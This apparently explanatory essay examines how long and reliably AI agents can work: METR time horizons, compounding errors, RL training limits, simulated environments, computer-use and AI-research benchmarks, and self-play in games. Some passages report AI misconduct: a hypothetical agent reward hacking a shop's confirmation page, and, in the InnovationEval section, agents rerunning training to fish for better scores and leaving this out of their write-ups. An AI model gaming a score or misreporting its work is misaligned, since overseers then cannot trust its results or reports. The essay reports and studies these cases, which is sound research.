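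Claude Opus 4.5 fits the half-life model much less well. On METR's older task suite, it had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, from which the half-life model predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes. METR measured 27 minutes, which is 0.09 times the 50% horizon. METR's announcement, reproduced in *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*, attributed the gap to a "flatter logistic success curve". This means Opus 4.5 did well on long tasks but failed more of the shorter ones than a constant hazard rate would predict.

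Imprecise measurement probably explains some of this gap. *How to game the METR plot* reports that only 14 of METR's tasks took people between one and four hours, and METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) puts the lower end of the interval for Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 1 hour 49 minutes. From that value, the half-life model would predict an 80% horizon of 35 minutes, not far from the measured 27.

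According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the way the curves are fitted also lowers 80% horizons. Occasional failures on very easy tasks flatten the whole curve. Without the failures on tasks under 15 minutes, the 80% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 would have nearly doubled, to over two hours. Errors in the estimated task lengths have a similar effect, and METR guesses that correcting them would raise 80% horizons by about 20%. METR also found that curves with the same slope for every model best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit, which is a reason to suspect that the unusual slope for Opus 4.5 was partly noise.

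Another explanation is that the risk of failure falls as a task goes on. Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve,

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/\lambda)^{\kappa}}$$

which has a constant hazard when $\kappa = 1$ and a falling one when $\kappa$ is smaller. He found values between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for people. With $\kappa = 0.6$, the 80% horizon predicted for Opus 4.5 is 44 minutes, which closes most of the gap. The results persuaded Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, to give up the constant hazard in February 2026. He was still puzzled by Opus 4.5, because its large gap had led him to expect a value of $\kappa$ close to the human one, and Hamilton's estimate was about the same as for other agents.

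But a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same pattern without any change in risk during a task, as Ord had noted in a footnote to his first paper. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 20 hours on half of the tasks and 30 minutes on the other half. Over the whole set, its 50% horizon is about two hours and its 80% horizon is about 21 minutes. The ratio is 0.18, although the hazard is constant within each task. Nearly all the long tasks the agent completes are easy ones, so it appears to become less likely to fail once it has survived the first hour.

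Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that curves like METR's cannot distinguish these explanations, and proposes a test that uses repeated runs. If the hazard is constant within each task, two separate runs of a one-hour task both succeed as often as one run of a two-hour task. If the hazard falls as a task goes on, two successes on the one-hour task should be rarer than one success on the two-hour task. Zhao found no sign of a falling hazard in METR's public data. In the older suite, the results for all five leading models suggested a rising hazard. In the newer suite, that finding disappeared when Zhao kept only the tasks that METR had timed with people.

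A rising hazard could mean that errors build up, or only that long tasks are harder for agents than the time humans take on them suggests. The test also assumes that tasks of every length have the same spread of difficulty, which the data can't confirm. It comes from a single-author preprint for which AI assistants did much of the mathematics, so the positive finding needs checking. The negative finding, that METR's curves do not show agents becoming less likely to fail as a task goes on, rests on standard results in survival analysis.

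Other evidence also favours a mixture of tasks. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that difficulty for AI systems hardly changes as tasks go from 2 to 30 human minutes, then rises steadily. A small error in the measured success rate can therefore move a horizon a long way within that range, which includes the 27 minutes for Opus 4.5. Zhao also cites their finding that repeated runs of a model on the same task all had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent. In *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) allowed for differences in difficulty between tasks of equal length, and this alone changed the 80% horizons by a factor of about ten.

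The half-life model is therefore a useful rule of thumb, but there is little evidence that it describes what happens inside a run. Estimates of the horizon are least certain at high reliability. Ord notes that the Weibull curve and METR's curve fit the data about equally well, yet the Weibull curve's 99% horizon is a twentieth as long as METR's. Many jobs that an agent would do without supervision need at least 99% reliability.

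### Do errors have to compound?

In a 2023 talk with a slide headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed", Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, applied the compounding calculation to single tokens. An autoregressive model generates one token at a time, each conditioned on the ones before it. If each token has a probability $e$ of making the answer unacceptable, an answer of $n$ tokens stays acceptable with probability $(1-e)^n$. However small $e$ is, this probability shrinks towards zero as the answer gets longer.

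The argument holds only if errors are independent, equally likely throughout the task and impossible to undo. Even then, doubling the task's length would only require halving the error rate $e$, and training can keep reducing $e$, so the argument does not set a maximum length.

The assumption that errors are permanent is the least realistic one for agents. A coding agent that makes a bad edit usually sees a test fail and can try again. If an agent makes an error in 1% of its steps but repairs nine out of ten, the rate of lasting errors is 0.1%, and the 50% horizon rises from 69 steps to 693. RL can teach such repairs because an attempt that recovers earns the full reward. People's success falls more slowly with task length than a constant hazard predicts, and Ord suggests that they may be better at correcting earlier mistakes. He adds that averaging over people of different skill would produce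 the same curve. An agent also has to notice an error to repair it, and a misread instruction may go unnoticed until somebody inspects the finished work.

Sinha and colleagues tested whether errors are equally likely throughout a task. They gave models a dictionary pairing common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, so any failure is a failure of execution. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But within 15 turns, even the best model tested this way, which had 32 billion weights and did no reasoning before its answers, was getting the total right less than half the time.

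Accuracy at each turn also fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers to contain a chosen share of errors. Even with a fully correct history, accuracy was somewhat lower at turn 100 than at the start, which they attribute to the longer context. Accuracy fell further when the history contained more errors, an effect they call self-conditioning. They suggest that a model trained to continue text plausibly will add more mistakes to a text already full of them. Models with more than 200 billion weights handled a long, correct history almost perfectly, but errors in the history still lowered their accuracy.

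On these results, LeCun's formula is too optimistic about models that answer directly, because their errors become more frequent. But reasoning models, versions of Qwen3 trained with RL to think before answering, kept the same accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. RL may have shifted the models from continuing the text towards getting the answer right. However, the set-up also removed their earlier reasoning from the context, and deleting old turns helped models without such training too, so RL may explain only part of this result.

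Reasoning also increased the amount of work a model could do in one turn. In a test of adding up the values of many words at once, DeepSeek-V3 could handle no more than six words at 80% accuracy when answering directly. R1, which DeepSeek built from the same base model, handled over 100, Claude Sonnet 4 handled 432, and GPT-5 handled 2,176. Adding numbers is far simpler than running a project, and corrected mistakes earn no credit in this test, but the results show that the same basic architecture can sustain very different lengths of work depending on how developers train and run it.

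### New ability or more reliable ability?

RL can only reinforce what a model already does at least occasionally. Researchers dispute whether it teaches anything new, and much of the evidence uses pass@$k$, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. A problem with success rate $p$ contributes $1-(1-p)^k$. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 10% of the time, and RL raises one to 90% but lowers the other to zero. Pass@1 rises from 10% to 45%. But with 100 attempts at each problem, the base model almost certainly solves both and the trained model only one.

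Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern across several model families, in mathematics, code and visual reasoning. RL-trained models did better when $k$ was small, but their base models overtook them when it was large. The base models could also already produce the reasoning found in the trained models' answers. Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model limits what RL achieves, whereas distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's answers, can add new ways of reasoning.

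One reply is that the training was too short. Liu and colleagues reported in 2025 that much longer training, known as ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), widened the range of problems a model could solve, mainly in areas where the base model had solved few. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes a similar case for curriculum training, which orders tasks by difficulty.

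Later experiments found both effects. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained two open models of 12 and 14 billion weights with GRPO on 48,000 mathematics problems. The most common result was higher pass@1 and lower pass@1024, as Yue and colleagues had reported. On a planning puzzle called BoxNet, which the base model rarely solved, training on mathematics raised the larger model's pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. Adding 5,000 programming problems to the training reversed the direction of the change in pass@1024 on a set of coding contests.

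Cheng and colleagues also compared the strategies in 16 answers per question from the larger model before training and 16 after. The average number of different strategies fell from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that was missing from the base model's 16. On one programming question, all the base model's answers compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the trained model's 16 used a faster binary search. This is weak evidence that RL produced new strategies, because a strategy that the base model uses in 2% of its answers would be missing from a sample of 16 about 72% of the time. Cheng and colleagues favour a theory in which RL only changes how often a model selects each existing strategy. They prove that this could raise or lower pass@1024, so a change in that score in either direction would not show whether the model has learned a new strategy.

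The dispute matters less for the length of an agent's work than it seems. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time already has every ability that a 100-step task needs, but it will almost never complete one. At 99.9% per step, it would complete the task about 90% of the time without having learned a new kind of step. This improvement would look like a new ability even by the pass@$k$ measure, because the untrained agent would have less than a 3% chance of succeeding even once in 1,024 attempts. Drawing many answers from a base model is also a poor substitute for reliability in most real work, because someone has to pick out the correct answer, and an agent cannot repeat actions such as sending an email until one version works.

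Greater reliability cannot help with a step that the agent never gets right, and the repeated runs in METR's data suggest that many failures involve such steps. The loss of rare strategies could also hurt an agent on long tasks, since it often has to try a different approach when one fails. Gains in one subject may also not carry over to another. When Cheng and colleagues trained their two models on the same mathematics problems, the models' performance on many other subjects moved in opposite directions. RL can therefore lengthen an agent's work in the areas it has practised without making it more autonomous elsewhere.

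### How returns change with more training

Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, found that the success rate on held-out problems follows an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of the computing power spent on RL. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey updated since its first release, gives the formula as

$$r_C = r_0 + \frac{A - r_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

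where $C$ is the computing power, $r_0$ the starting success rate and $A$ the ceiling. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the amount that achieves half of the possible gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. Suppose a model starts at 30% with a ceiling of 60% and $B = 1$. It reaches 45% at $C_{\text{mid}}$ and about 57% with ten times as much computing power. No further amount of training on the same recipe could add more than three points.

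The formula separates two kinds of improvement that people often confuse. Raising $B$ or lowering $C_{\text{mid}}$ gets a model to the same ceiling sooner, while raising $A$ lifts the ceiling itself, so the model can reach a level that the old recipe never would. Comparing two methods at a single budget cannot show which kind of improvement has happened.

Khatri and colleagues based their recipe on experiments that took more than 400,000 hours of processor time. According to the survey, model size mattered most. A large mixture-of-experts model matched an eight-billion-weight model with a sixth of the RL computing power, then surpassed it. So the ceiling is specific to a model and recipe, and developers can raise it through better pretraining without changing the method. When a model trained on both mathematics and code, the formula also held for each separately.

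These curves are less informative about long tasks. Khatri and colleagues fitted them to held-out problems of the same kind as the training problems, so the curves don't show how well the gains carry over to other work. Small differences in where single-step success levels off also have a large effect on the length of task an agent can complete. An agent that levelled off at 99% would have a 50% horizon of 69 steps, compared with 693 steps at 99.9%. A fitted curve could easily miss the difference between those two ceilings.

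Cheng and colleagues tested such forecasts by fitting curves to the early part of training and predicting the rest. The accuracy of their predictions depended on the mix of training problems and the subject of the test. In their theory, the S-shaped curve and a straight line can both approximate the same process over a limited range. On the straight line, each doubling of computing power adds the same number of points, with no ceiling. Two forecasters could therefore fit the same early results equally well and still disagree about whether more RL will keep raising scores.

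## Where does training on simulated tasks stop producing autonomy?

Training on simulated tasks works best where a developer can restart a task thousands of times and a program can check each result. AI companies are betting that the skills it teaches will carry over to work that lacks one or both features. According to Dwarkesh Patel's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026), they are betting that a model that has practised millions of checkable tasks in thousands of environments will become good at long, ambiguous work in general, including work that takes weeks and runs into problems. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, AJ Kourabi and Dylan Patel (2026) reported that the companies were concentrating on using more computing power for RL, and that this was producing major gains. Dwarkesh Patel doubts that such training will be enough unless models also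 learn from their deployment.

### Checking a result and repeating a task

Patel argues that RL needs tasks that are not only checkable but also "grindable", meaning that a developer can run many attempts in parallel against a simulator that starts in the same state and responds in the same way each time. Software is ideal for this because a developer can copy a project with a missing feature a thousand times and set an agent to work on each copy. GRPO compares attempts at the same task, so identical starting points help it attribute differences in reward to what the agents did. An order on Amazon is about as easy to check as a bug fix, but Amazon would soon detect and block a thousand bots trying the same checkout.

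A business is much harder to repeat than a checkout. If an agent has a 1% chance of making a shop profitable within a year, GRPO would need about 104 attempts to get its first useful group, by the earlier calculation. At the $100,000 that Andon Labs gave its San Francisco shop, those attempts would cost $10.4 million, and running them one after another would take 104 years. Opening the shops at the same time would be faster, but their streets and customers would differ, so training would reward good locations along with good decisions. A lawsuit or an election is even harder to repeat, because it happens once and the opponents adapt.

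People can learn from a handful of such experiences. Patel roughly estimates that models in training are about a millionth as efficient with data as people, so a domain that offers only a few slow trials gives them almost nothing to learn from. Defenders of the bet answer that training is a one-time cost, which developers spread over billions of user sessions. They care about how quickly a model learns within a session, which Patel agrees has been improving.

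In July 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* announced a benchmark that tests learning within a session by having models play a complex board game repeatedly. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not improve over 30 games, even though they had a place to write down what they had learned. This is only one game, but a general learner should benefit from this kind of repeated practice at an unfamiliar task.

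Various kinds of work meet the two conditions to different degrees:

| Work | Can a program check the result? | Can a developer restart it cheaply? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing a bug | Usually | Yes |
| Ordering from a live website | Usually | Only with a copy of the site |
| Running a shop for a year | Yes, by its profit | No |
| Machine-learning research | Only when the goal is a score | Yes, but each attempt can take days |

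### Computer use as a test case

Patel's main example is computer use, in which an agent operates ordinary programs and websites through the screen. He was puzzled by its slow progress, because the results are easy to check. He grants that part of the reason is that models see less good visual data in pretraining and that an hour of video takes up about a million tokens. But he thinks people underrate the difficulty of practising on live websites. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic had told Patel in an earlier interview that computer use was behind his expectations, though he called this a temporary lapse.

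AI can already outscore people on short computer tasks. The tracker gentic.news lists a score of 83.4% for Claude Opus 4.8 on OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of 369 tasks on an Ubuntu desktop, compared with 72.4% for people. The benchmark's successor, OSWorld 2.0, is much harder. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reports that it has 108 workflows, which take people a median of about 1.6 hours. According to Epoch AI, an agent must pass every checkpoint to complete a workflow, and each workflow has about 27 on average.

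In the first published results for OSWorld 2.0, Claude Opus 4.8 had the best result, completing 20.6% of the workflows (about 22). Steel.dev, a company that tracks agent benchmarks, has since listed 31.4% (about 34) for Claude Opus 5, in a run by the benchmark's co-author Snorkel AI, and 32.0% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, as reported by Meta. OpenAI's figure of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra is a partial score, which is the average share of checkpoints that an agent passes. Claude Opus 5 has a partial score of 68.3% but completes less than a third of the workflows.

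Twelve more workflows within a few months is quick progress, and it fits Patel's forecast that computer use would improve a lot once coding agents could build faithful copies of applications for other agents to practise on. However, OSWorld runs on virtual machines that a developer can reset, so these scores do not measure how well agents cope with live websites.

A comparison with software also supports Patel's view. An agent that completes under a third of workflows with a median length of 1.6 hours probably has a 50% time horizon well below 1.6 hours. On software tasks, METR measured a time horizon of about twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6, an older model. The two benchmarks time people and score work differently, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large gap.

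The kinds of failure are harder to reconcile with his diagnosis. The OSWorld 2.0 paper describes agents that lose track of constraints, drop information they need later, overlook hidden changes and don't verify their work. Luna, the agent that ran Andon Labs' shop, similarly forgot its own attendance policy. More practice on copied websites might help, but agents have these weaknesses in long work generally, and repeatability alone does not explain them.

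### How developers build environments

An environment needs a starting state, a set of permitted actions, a rule for what each action changes and a way to compute the reward. Specialists can write all of these by hand. Agents' Last Exam, for example, is a benchmark of more than 1,000 tasks from experts in 55 professional subfields. Agents operate real software on Windows and Linux machines that developers can reset. Developers can also copy a familiar application, such as Slack or Gmail, and fill it with the same invented messages before every attempt. Patel says this copying is, for now, too labour-intensive to do on a large scale.

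Li and colleagues describe two ways to automate the work. In symbolic synthesis, a model writes the environment as code, along with explicit rules for scoring attempts. Early versions started from existing tasks, later ones from real-world material, and the most recent invent the whole setting. DeepSeek trained V3.2 on generated environments on a large scale. In neural synthesis, a neural network simulates the environment by predicting what the agent would see after each action, as an image, text or an internal summary. This makes it easy to produce new situations, but the network can be wrong about the real world, and the agent will then learn to succeed in an inaccurate simulation.

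A company called Induction Labs let a model explore a computer terminal by itself and used only that experience to train a network to simulate the terminal. IBTimes UK's *David Li's AI Experiment Let the Model Choose What to Explore* reports the company's claims that the model reached up to five times as many different states as one following a fixed policy, and that the resulting network beat GPT-5.6 Sol at simulating a terminal. Even if the claims hold up, they are little evidence that a network could simulate courts or customers, because a terminal is already among the easiest things to restart.

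AI companies rarely disclose what they pay for environments. Patel estimates that they now spend billions of dollars, and The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion over the following year. Running the environments is expensive too. Snorkel AI estimates on its *Computer Use* leaderboard that one pass through OSWorld 2.0 costs $1,880 with GPT-5.5, or about $17 per workflow. Eight attempts at each workflow, enough for one round of GRPO, would therefore cost about $15,000. A company pays less than list price to run its own model, but training takes many rounds.

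A model can also reward hack in any environment, which means earning the reward without doing the task. Suppose a copy of an online shop counts an order as complete when the confirmation page loads, and an agent learns to open that page directly. If the agent uses this trick in 5% of attempts and actually buys something in 1%, training reinforces the trick five times as often. A developer who notices can fix the check, but thousands of environments contain thousands of checks, and a model that writes them will also make mistakes. Li and colleagues find well-established methods for evaluating an environment's correctness, but much less research on how closely it matches the real setting. Even a perfect check is of limited use if simulated customers buy things that real customers wouldn't.

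### How far practice carries over

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, is a prominent sceptic about transfer. In a November 2025 interview with Patel, he said that models generalize dramatically worse than people do. He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and masters every technique, and said he would expect a student who did well after only 100 hours to have the better career. He also suspected that developers design training environments with benchmarks in mind, which would raise scores faster than usefulness.

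Sutskever gave examples but no measurements, and he compared models with people, who are a demanding standard. A model that generalizes poorly could still become autonomous across many jobs if developers trained it on enough similar ones. Whether this approach works therefore depends on how well each skill transfers to other tasks and how many environments developers can afford.

In open models, some skill does carry over from one subject to another. Huan and colleagues compared more than 20 open reasoning models in 2025 and found that most of those that did well in mathematics had not transferred their gains to other subjects. They then trained a 14-billion-weight model on mathematics alone. With RL, the gains generalized well to other subjects, while training on worked solutions often made the model forget general abilities. Cheng and colleagues found less consistent effects from mathematics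 training. It helped one of their two models with a planning puzzle, but on many other subjects one model improved while the other got worse.

All of these tests used short problems with definite answers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that a model's performance may degrade when developers train it at a short context length and serve it at a longer one. Patel infers from this that practice on short tasks doesn't necessarily prepare a model for long ones, though he admits he may be reading too much into the remark. He probably is, because Amodei was explaining how models handle more text than they saw in training, which is a different skill from keeping a project on course.

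Other evidence, however, suggests that models can sustain long tasks they haven't practised. Reasoning models stayed accurate throughout Sinha and colleagues' adding task, although nothing suggests that they had trained on it. METR's longest tasks are also probably longer than most tasks developers can afford to repeat thousands of times in training. If so, agents that complete them have applied at least some skill learned on shorter tasks to longer tasks of the same kind.

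The best evidence of transfer to less checkable work comes from inside OpenAI. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that between August and October, OpenAI's agents succeeded unaided on 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analytical tasks, and only 43% of tasks that involved building research infrastructure. If RL improved only what a program can check, we would expect the opposite order. But the communication tasks may have been shorter, and people can more easily overlook flaws in a summary than code that crashes. Pretraining could also explain the result, since language models wrote fluent summaries before developers trained them to act as agents.

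### Research with and without a score

AI research is a good test of the bet because an agent can repeat its experiments in a data centre, but no program can check whether the resulting paper is good. Kirgis and colleagues took the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, but not yet made public. One was about how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how to control them. The other was about detecting when a model for tabular data is given data unlike what it was built for. They gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use, processors for experiments and web access.

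The original authors then graded the agents' papers on the conference's six-point scale and gave one a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections. Before the experiment, twelve of the study's collaborators had estimated the chance of a weak acceptance or better, and their median estimate was 30%.

The agents did all the engineering without help. They repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments, and their opening ideas resembled the authors' own. They did much worse at deciding what to do when an idea failed. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent discarded six approaches within 14 hours, based mostly on small artificial tests. With 110 hours left before the original deadline, it wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Each agent could ask a separate copy of the model to review its drafts, and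 in fifteen rounds no review recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both used less than half of their budget for model use.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's harness and saw most of the same failures. This agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days and left nearly 100 hours unused. It found a real dataset to test on, which was an improvement over the first attempt.

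Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the submissions. Some of the study's core team are also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, which they disclose. Bias might explain a harsh grade, but not why an agent stopped with most of its money left or ignored its own reviewer. The requirement to submit a paper is a more serious concern, because an agent without a good result could not say so and abstain. This may have pushed it towards a weak negative finding.

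Using the reviewing model's verdicts as the reward might make research checkable. Kirgis and colleagues consider this but cannot tell how good the reviewer is, because both papers were bad and a model that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. Even with a reliable reviewer, repeating the runs would be a problem. The two main runs each used a little over $1,000 in model usage, so a group of eight would cost about $9,000 and take most of a week to produce a single comparison.

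Epoch AI's InnovationEval needs no reviewer because its research problem has a numerical score. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the task as inventing a training technique that beats a strong existing one. Results are compared with SDPO, a technique humans recently invented in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had never seen the SDPO paper, and each had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access.

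On a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it slowed training considerably. The figure fell to 15% when Epoch compared scores at similar running times and excluded improvements that broke the task's rules. Fable's method achieved none of the gain. Both agents repeated almost identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and Fable wrote that it was doing so "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the trained model). Fable mentioned the reruns only in passing in its final write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking in their study. This may be because a numerical target makes such cheating more tempting than a reviewer's opinion does, but the two studies also used mostly different models.

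Epoch also tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, and gave Fable 5 the full text. Astra came closest, but none of the models matched the original result, so lack of originality was only part of the problem. The claim that agents can already do the engineering of AI research therefore looks too broad. They can get experiments running, but getting a delicate method to work may take some of the same judgement that they lacked in choosing what to try.

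InnovationEval has so far used a single invention, and Epoch chose it knowing that it had worked. Many human projects with 3,000 hours of processor time also fail. A fairer comparison would give the same task to several human researchers and count how many matched SDPO. Owen and Bye add that recent models did far better than those of a year earlier would have. It is also unclear whether the models' training included whole research projects. If it didn't, their failures show that training on shorter tasks transferred poorly, but not that training on whole projects would fail.

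### Can agents build the missing environments?

Patel accepts much of the most optimistic reply to his argument, which is that once coding agents can reproduce whole applications, they can build the training environments that computer use lacks and get good practice from doing so. OpenAI's agents still fail most of the time when they try to build environments alone, but a developer can generate many and keep only those that pass tests, so even a low success rate could be useful. The shortage of environments therefore looks temporary for work done entirely in software.

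Simulating people is harder than simulating an Atari game. Patel cites EfficientZero as a hopeful precedent. This game-playing program would probably beat a human novice after each had spent two hours on an unfamiliar Atari game, because it plays dozens of imagined games for every step in the real one. But an Atari game has a few fixed rules, and a player can learn most of them in two hours. A year of sales in one neighbourhood doesn't show how customers would have reacted to prices the shop never charged. An agent that builds its own simulated shop has to guess those reactions, and more practice in the simulation will not correct the guess.

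Developers can recreate some of the work of building a business inside a data centre, although Patel says they cannot. Vending-Bench 2 already simulates a simple business, and a developer could train agents in something similar. Practice there could teach an agent to keep enough cash in reserve and to consult its own rules months after writing them. That might well have helped Luna with its attendance policy, but not with judging what San Francisco shoppers want. A direct test of the laboratories' bet would be to train one agent in many simulated businesses, then have it and an otherwise identical agent without that training each run several real shops.

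## Why did self-play keep improving game programs, and does the reason carry over to language?

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess), learned by playing against itself, which gave it an opponent that improved as fast as it did. Its practice was also perfectly realistic from the start, because a simulated game of chess is a real game, whereas a simulated shop can misrepresent how customers behave. Most of the work that people want agents to do lacks at least one of these advantages.

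### AlphaZero's training loop

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a neural network that takes in a board position and outputs a list $\mathbf{p}$ of probabilities for the possible moves and a number $v$ that predicts the result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. The weights start out random, so both outputs are useless at first.

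Before each move in training, the program runs a tree search of 800 simulations. Each simulation follows one line of play from the current position. It favours moves that have a high probability under $\mathbf{p}$, that led to good positions in earlier simulations, or that the search has rarely tried. The share of simulations that went to each move gives a second list of probabilities, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, which is usually better than $\mathbf{p}$ because the search has looked ahead. The program draws its move from $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, then does the same for the other side. At the end of the game, the rules determine the result $z$, which is −1, 0 or 1.

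Training then adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce the loss

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term penalizes wrong predictions of the result. If the network predicted 0.2 for a player who went on to lose, the penalty is $(-1-0.2)^2$, or 1.44. The second term pulls the network's move probabilities towards the search's. If the network gave a move 10% but the search used half its simulations on it, training pushes that 10% towards 50%. The last term penalizes large weights.

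The program keeps improving because the search finds slightly better moves than the network proposes on its own. Once the network has learned to propose, without searching, the moves that the search took 800 simulations to find, the next search starts from better proposals and finds even better moves. The search relies on the network's own predictions, so it could reinforce the network's mistakes if the results of finished games didn't correct them.

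TD-Gammon learned backgammon by self-play in the 1990s. Silver and colleagues describe a later chess program, Meep, that started from random weights and beat international masters in 13 of 15 games after training by self-play. Meep judged positions by features that people had designed, whereas AlphaZero started with only the rules. AlphaZero passed the champion chess program Stockfish after four hours of training on thousands of specialized processors. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, it won 28 games and drew 72. It also beat the champion shogi program Elmo by 90 games to 8, with 2 draws. During training, it rediscovered each of the 12 most popular human chess openings.

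*Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and reinforcement learning, calls it surprising that one architecture could master three such different games. However, Silver and colleagues trained a separate copy for each game, so their general method produced specialized players.

### What the loop depended on

The rules determine who won, so no person has to judge anything in this loop. They have to cover every case, so Silver and colleagues counted chess games that ran too long as draws. Winning is also the goal itself, so a program that earns the reward has done what its developers wanted. A software test suite, by contrast, is only a proxy for what the software's user needs.

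The program can also restart the game freely. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess in nine hours, more than 1,300 a second. It used the same perfect simulator to choose each move, since every step of its tree search requires the exact position a move would produce.

An opponent at the program's own level makes the results informative. A beginner who plays only grandmasters loses every game and can't tell which moves were less bad, just as GRPO provides no training signal when every attempt at a task fails. Self-play keeps the difficulty right automatically, but there are other ways to do so. The chess program KnightCap reached master level by training against a strong computer opponent, with help from piece values its developers had set by hand.

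The remaining condition is mathematical. Chess is a two-player zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. Let $u(x, y)$ be the first player's average result when the players use strategies $x$ and $y$. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite game of this kind has a value $V$, provided that players may choose moves at random:

$$\max_x \min_y u(x,y) = \min_y \max_x u(x,y) = V$$

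A strategy $x$ that achieves the left-hand side is a minimax strategy. It guarantees an average of at least $V$ against any opponent, including one with an unfamiliar style. In a balanced game $V$ is zero, so the player never loses on average. In rock-paper-scissors, choosing each option a third of the time is a minimax strategy.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) explain in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that sound self-play methods converge on such a strategy. With enough computing power and memory, self-play could in principle solve any finite two-player zero-sum game. The method has to be sound because a program that learned only to beat its latest version at rock-paper-scissors would cycle from rock to paper to scissors forever. One remedy is to average the strategies from all rounds of training.

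The theorem makes it safe for a program to train only against itself, without ever playing a human, because a strategy that no opponent can exploit is good enough against all of them. Outside this class of games, a program can be hard to exploit and still play poorly with others.

### Conventions that fail with outsiders

Suppose a buyer and a seller have $100 to divide. Each demands an amount without seeing the other's demand. If the demands add up to $100 or less, both get what they asked for. Otherwise, both get nothing.

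Two copies of a model train on this game by self-play, one in each role. Early on, the seller happens to demand $70 more often than anything else, so the buyer learns to demand $30. Neither can now gain by changing its demand alone. If the seller demanded $60, it would get $10 less, and if it demanded $80, both would get nothing. The pair divides the full $100 in every game, so training has succeeded by its own measure.

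The seller then meets a person who expects an even split and demands $50. The demands add up to $120, and both get nothing. Further self-play won't help, since the pair already scores as well as any pair can. A second training run might settle on $40 for the seller and $60 for the buyer. If the first run's seller meets the second run's buyer, the demands come to $130 and the deal fails. If the second run's seller meets the first run's buyer, they demand only $70 in total and leave $30 unclaimed.

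Language consists largely of such conventions. Bakhtin and colleagues give the example of agents that learn from scratch to cooperate by exchanging messages. Even if the agents understood each other well, they would almost certainly not end up speaking English, and they would be poor partners for English speakers.

### Evidence from Diplomacy

Diplomacy allows a direct test of this problem. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and they all write their orders before revealing them at the same time. In the "no-press" version they cannot talk, but they still need allies, because a unit usually needs another's support to win an attack. Support counts only if it matches the other player's order exactly. If two players usually attack from one side and a newcomer supports an attack from the other side, the support is wasted.

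*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) trained an agent called DORA by self-play, without any human games. The work began with a two-player version of Diplomacy, which has the same map and enormous choice of orders as the full game but no allies. DORA scored 78% against top human players over 26 games, after an adjustment for luck. Self-play could therefore handle the game's complexity.

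A program trained to exploit this two-player agent beat it 90.5% of the time. So even where the theorem holds, real training can produce an agent that beats the best people but is still highly exploitable.

In the seven-player game, equally good players average 14.3% of the points. DORA scored 11.0% against six copies of SearchBot, an older agent built on human games, but SearchBot scored only 1.1% against six copies of DORA. An agent that started from human play and then improved through the same kind of self-play scored 36.3% against six copies of SearchBot.

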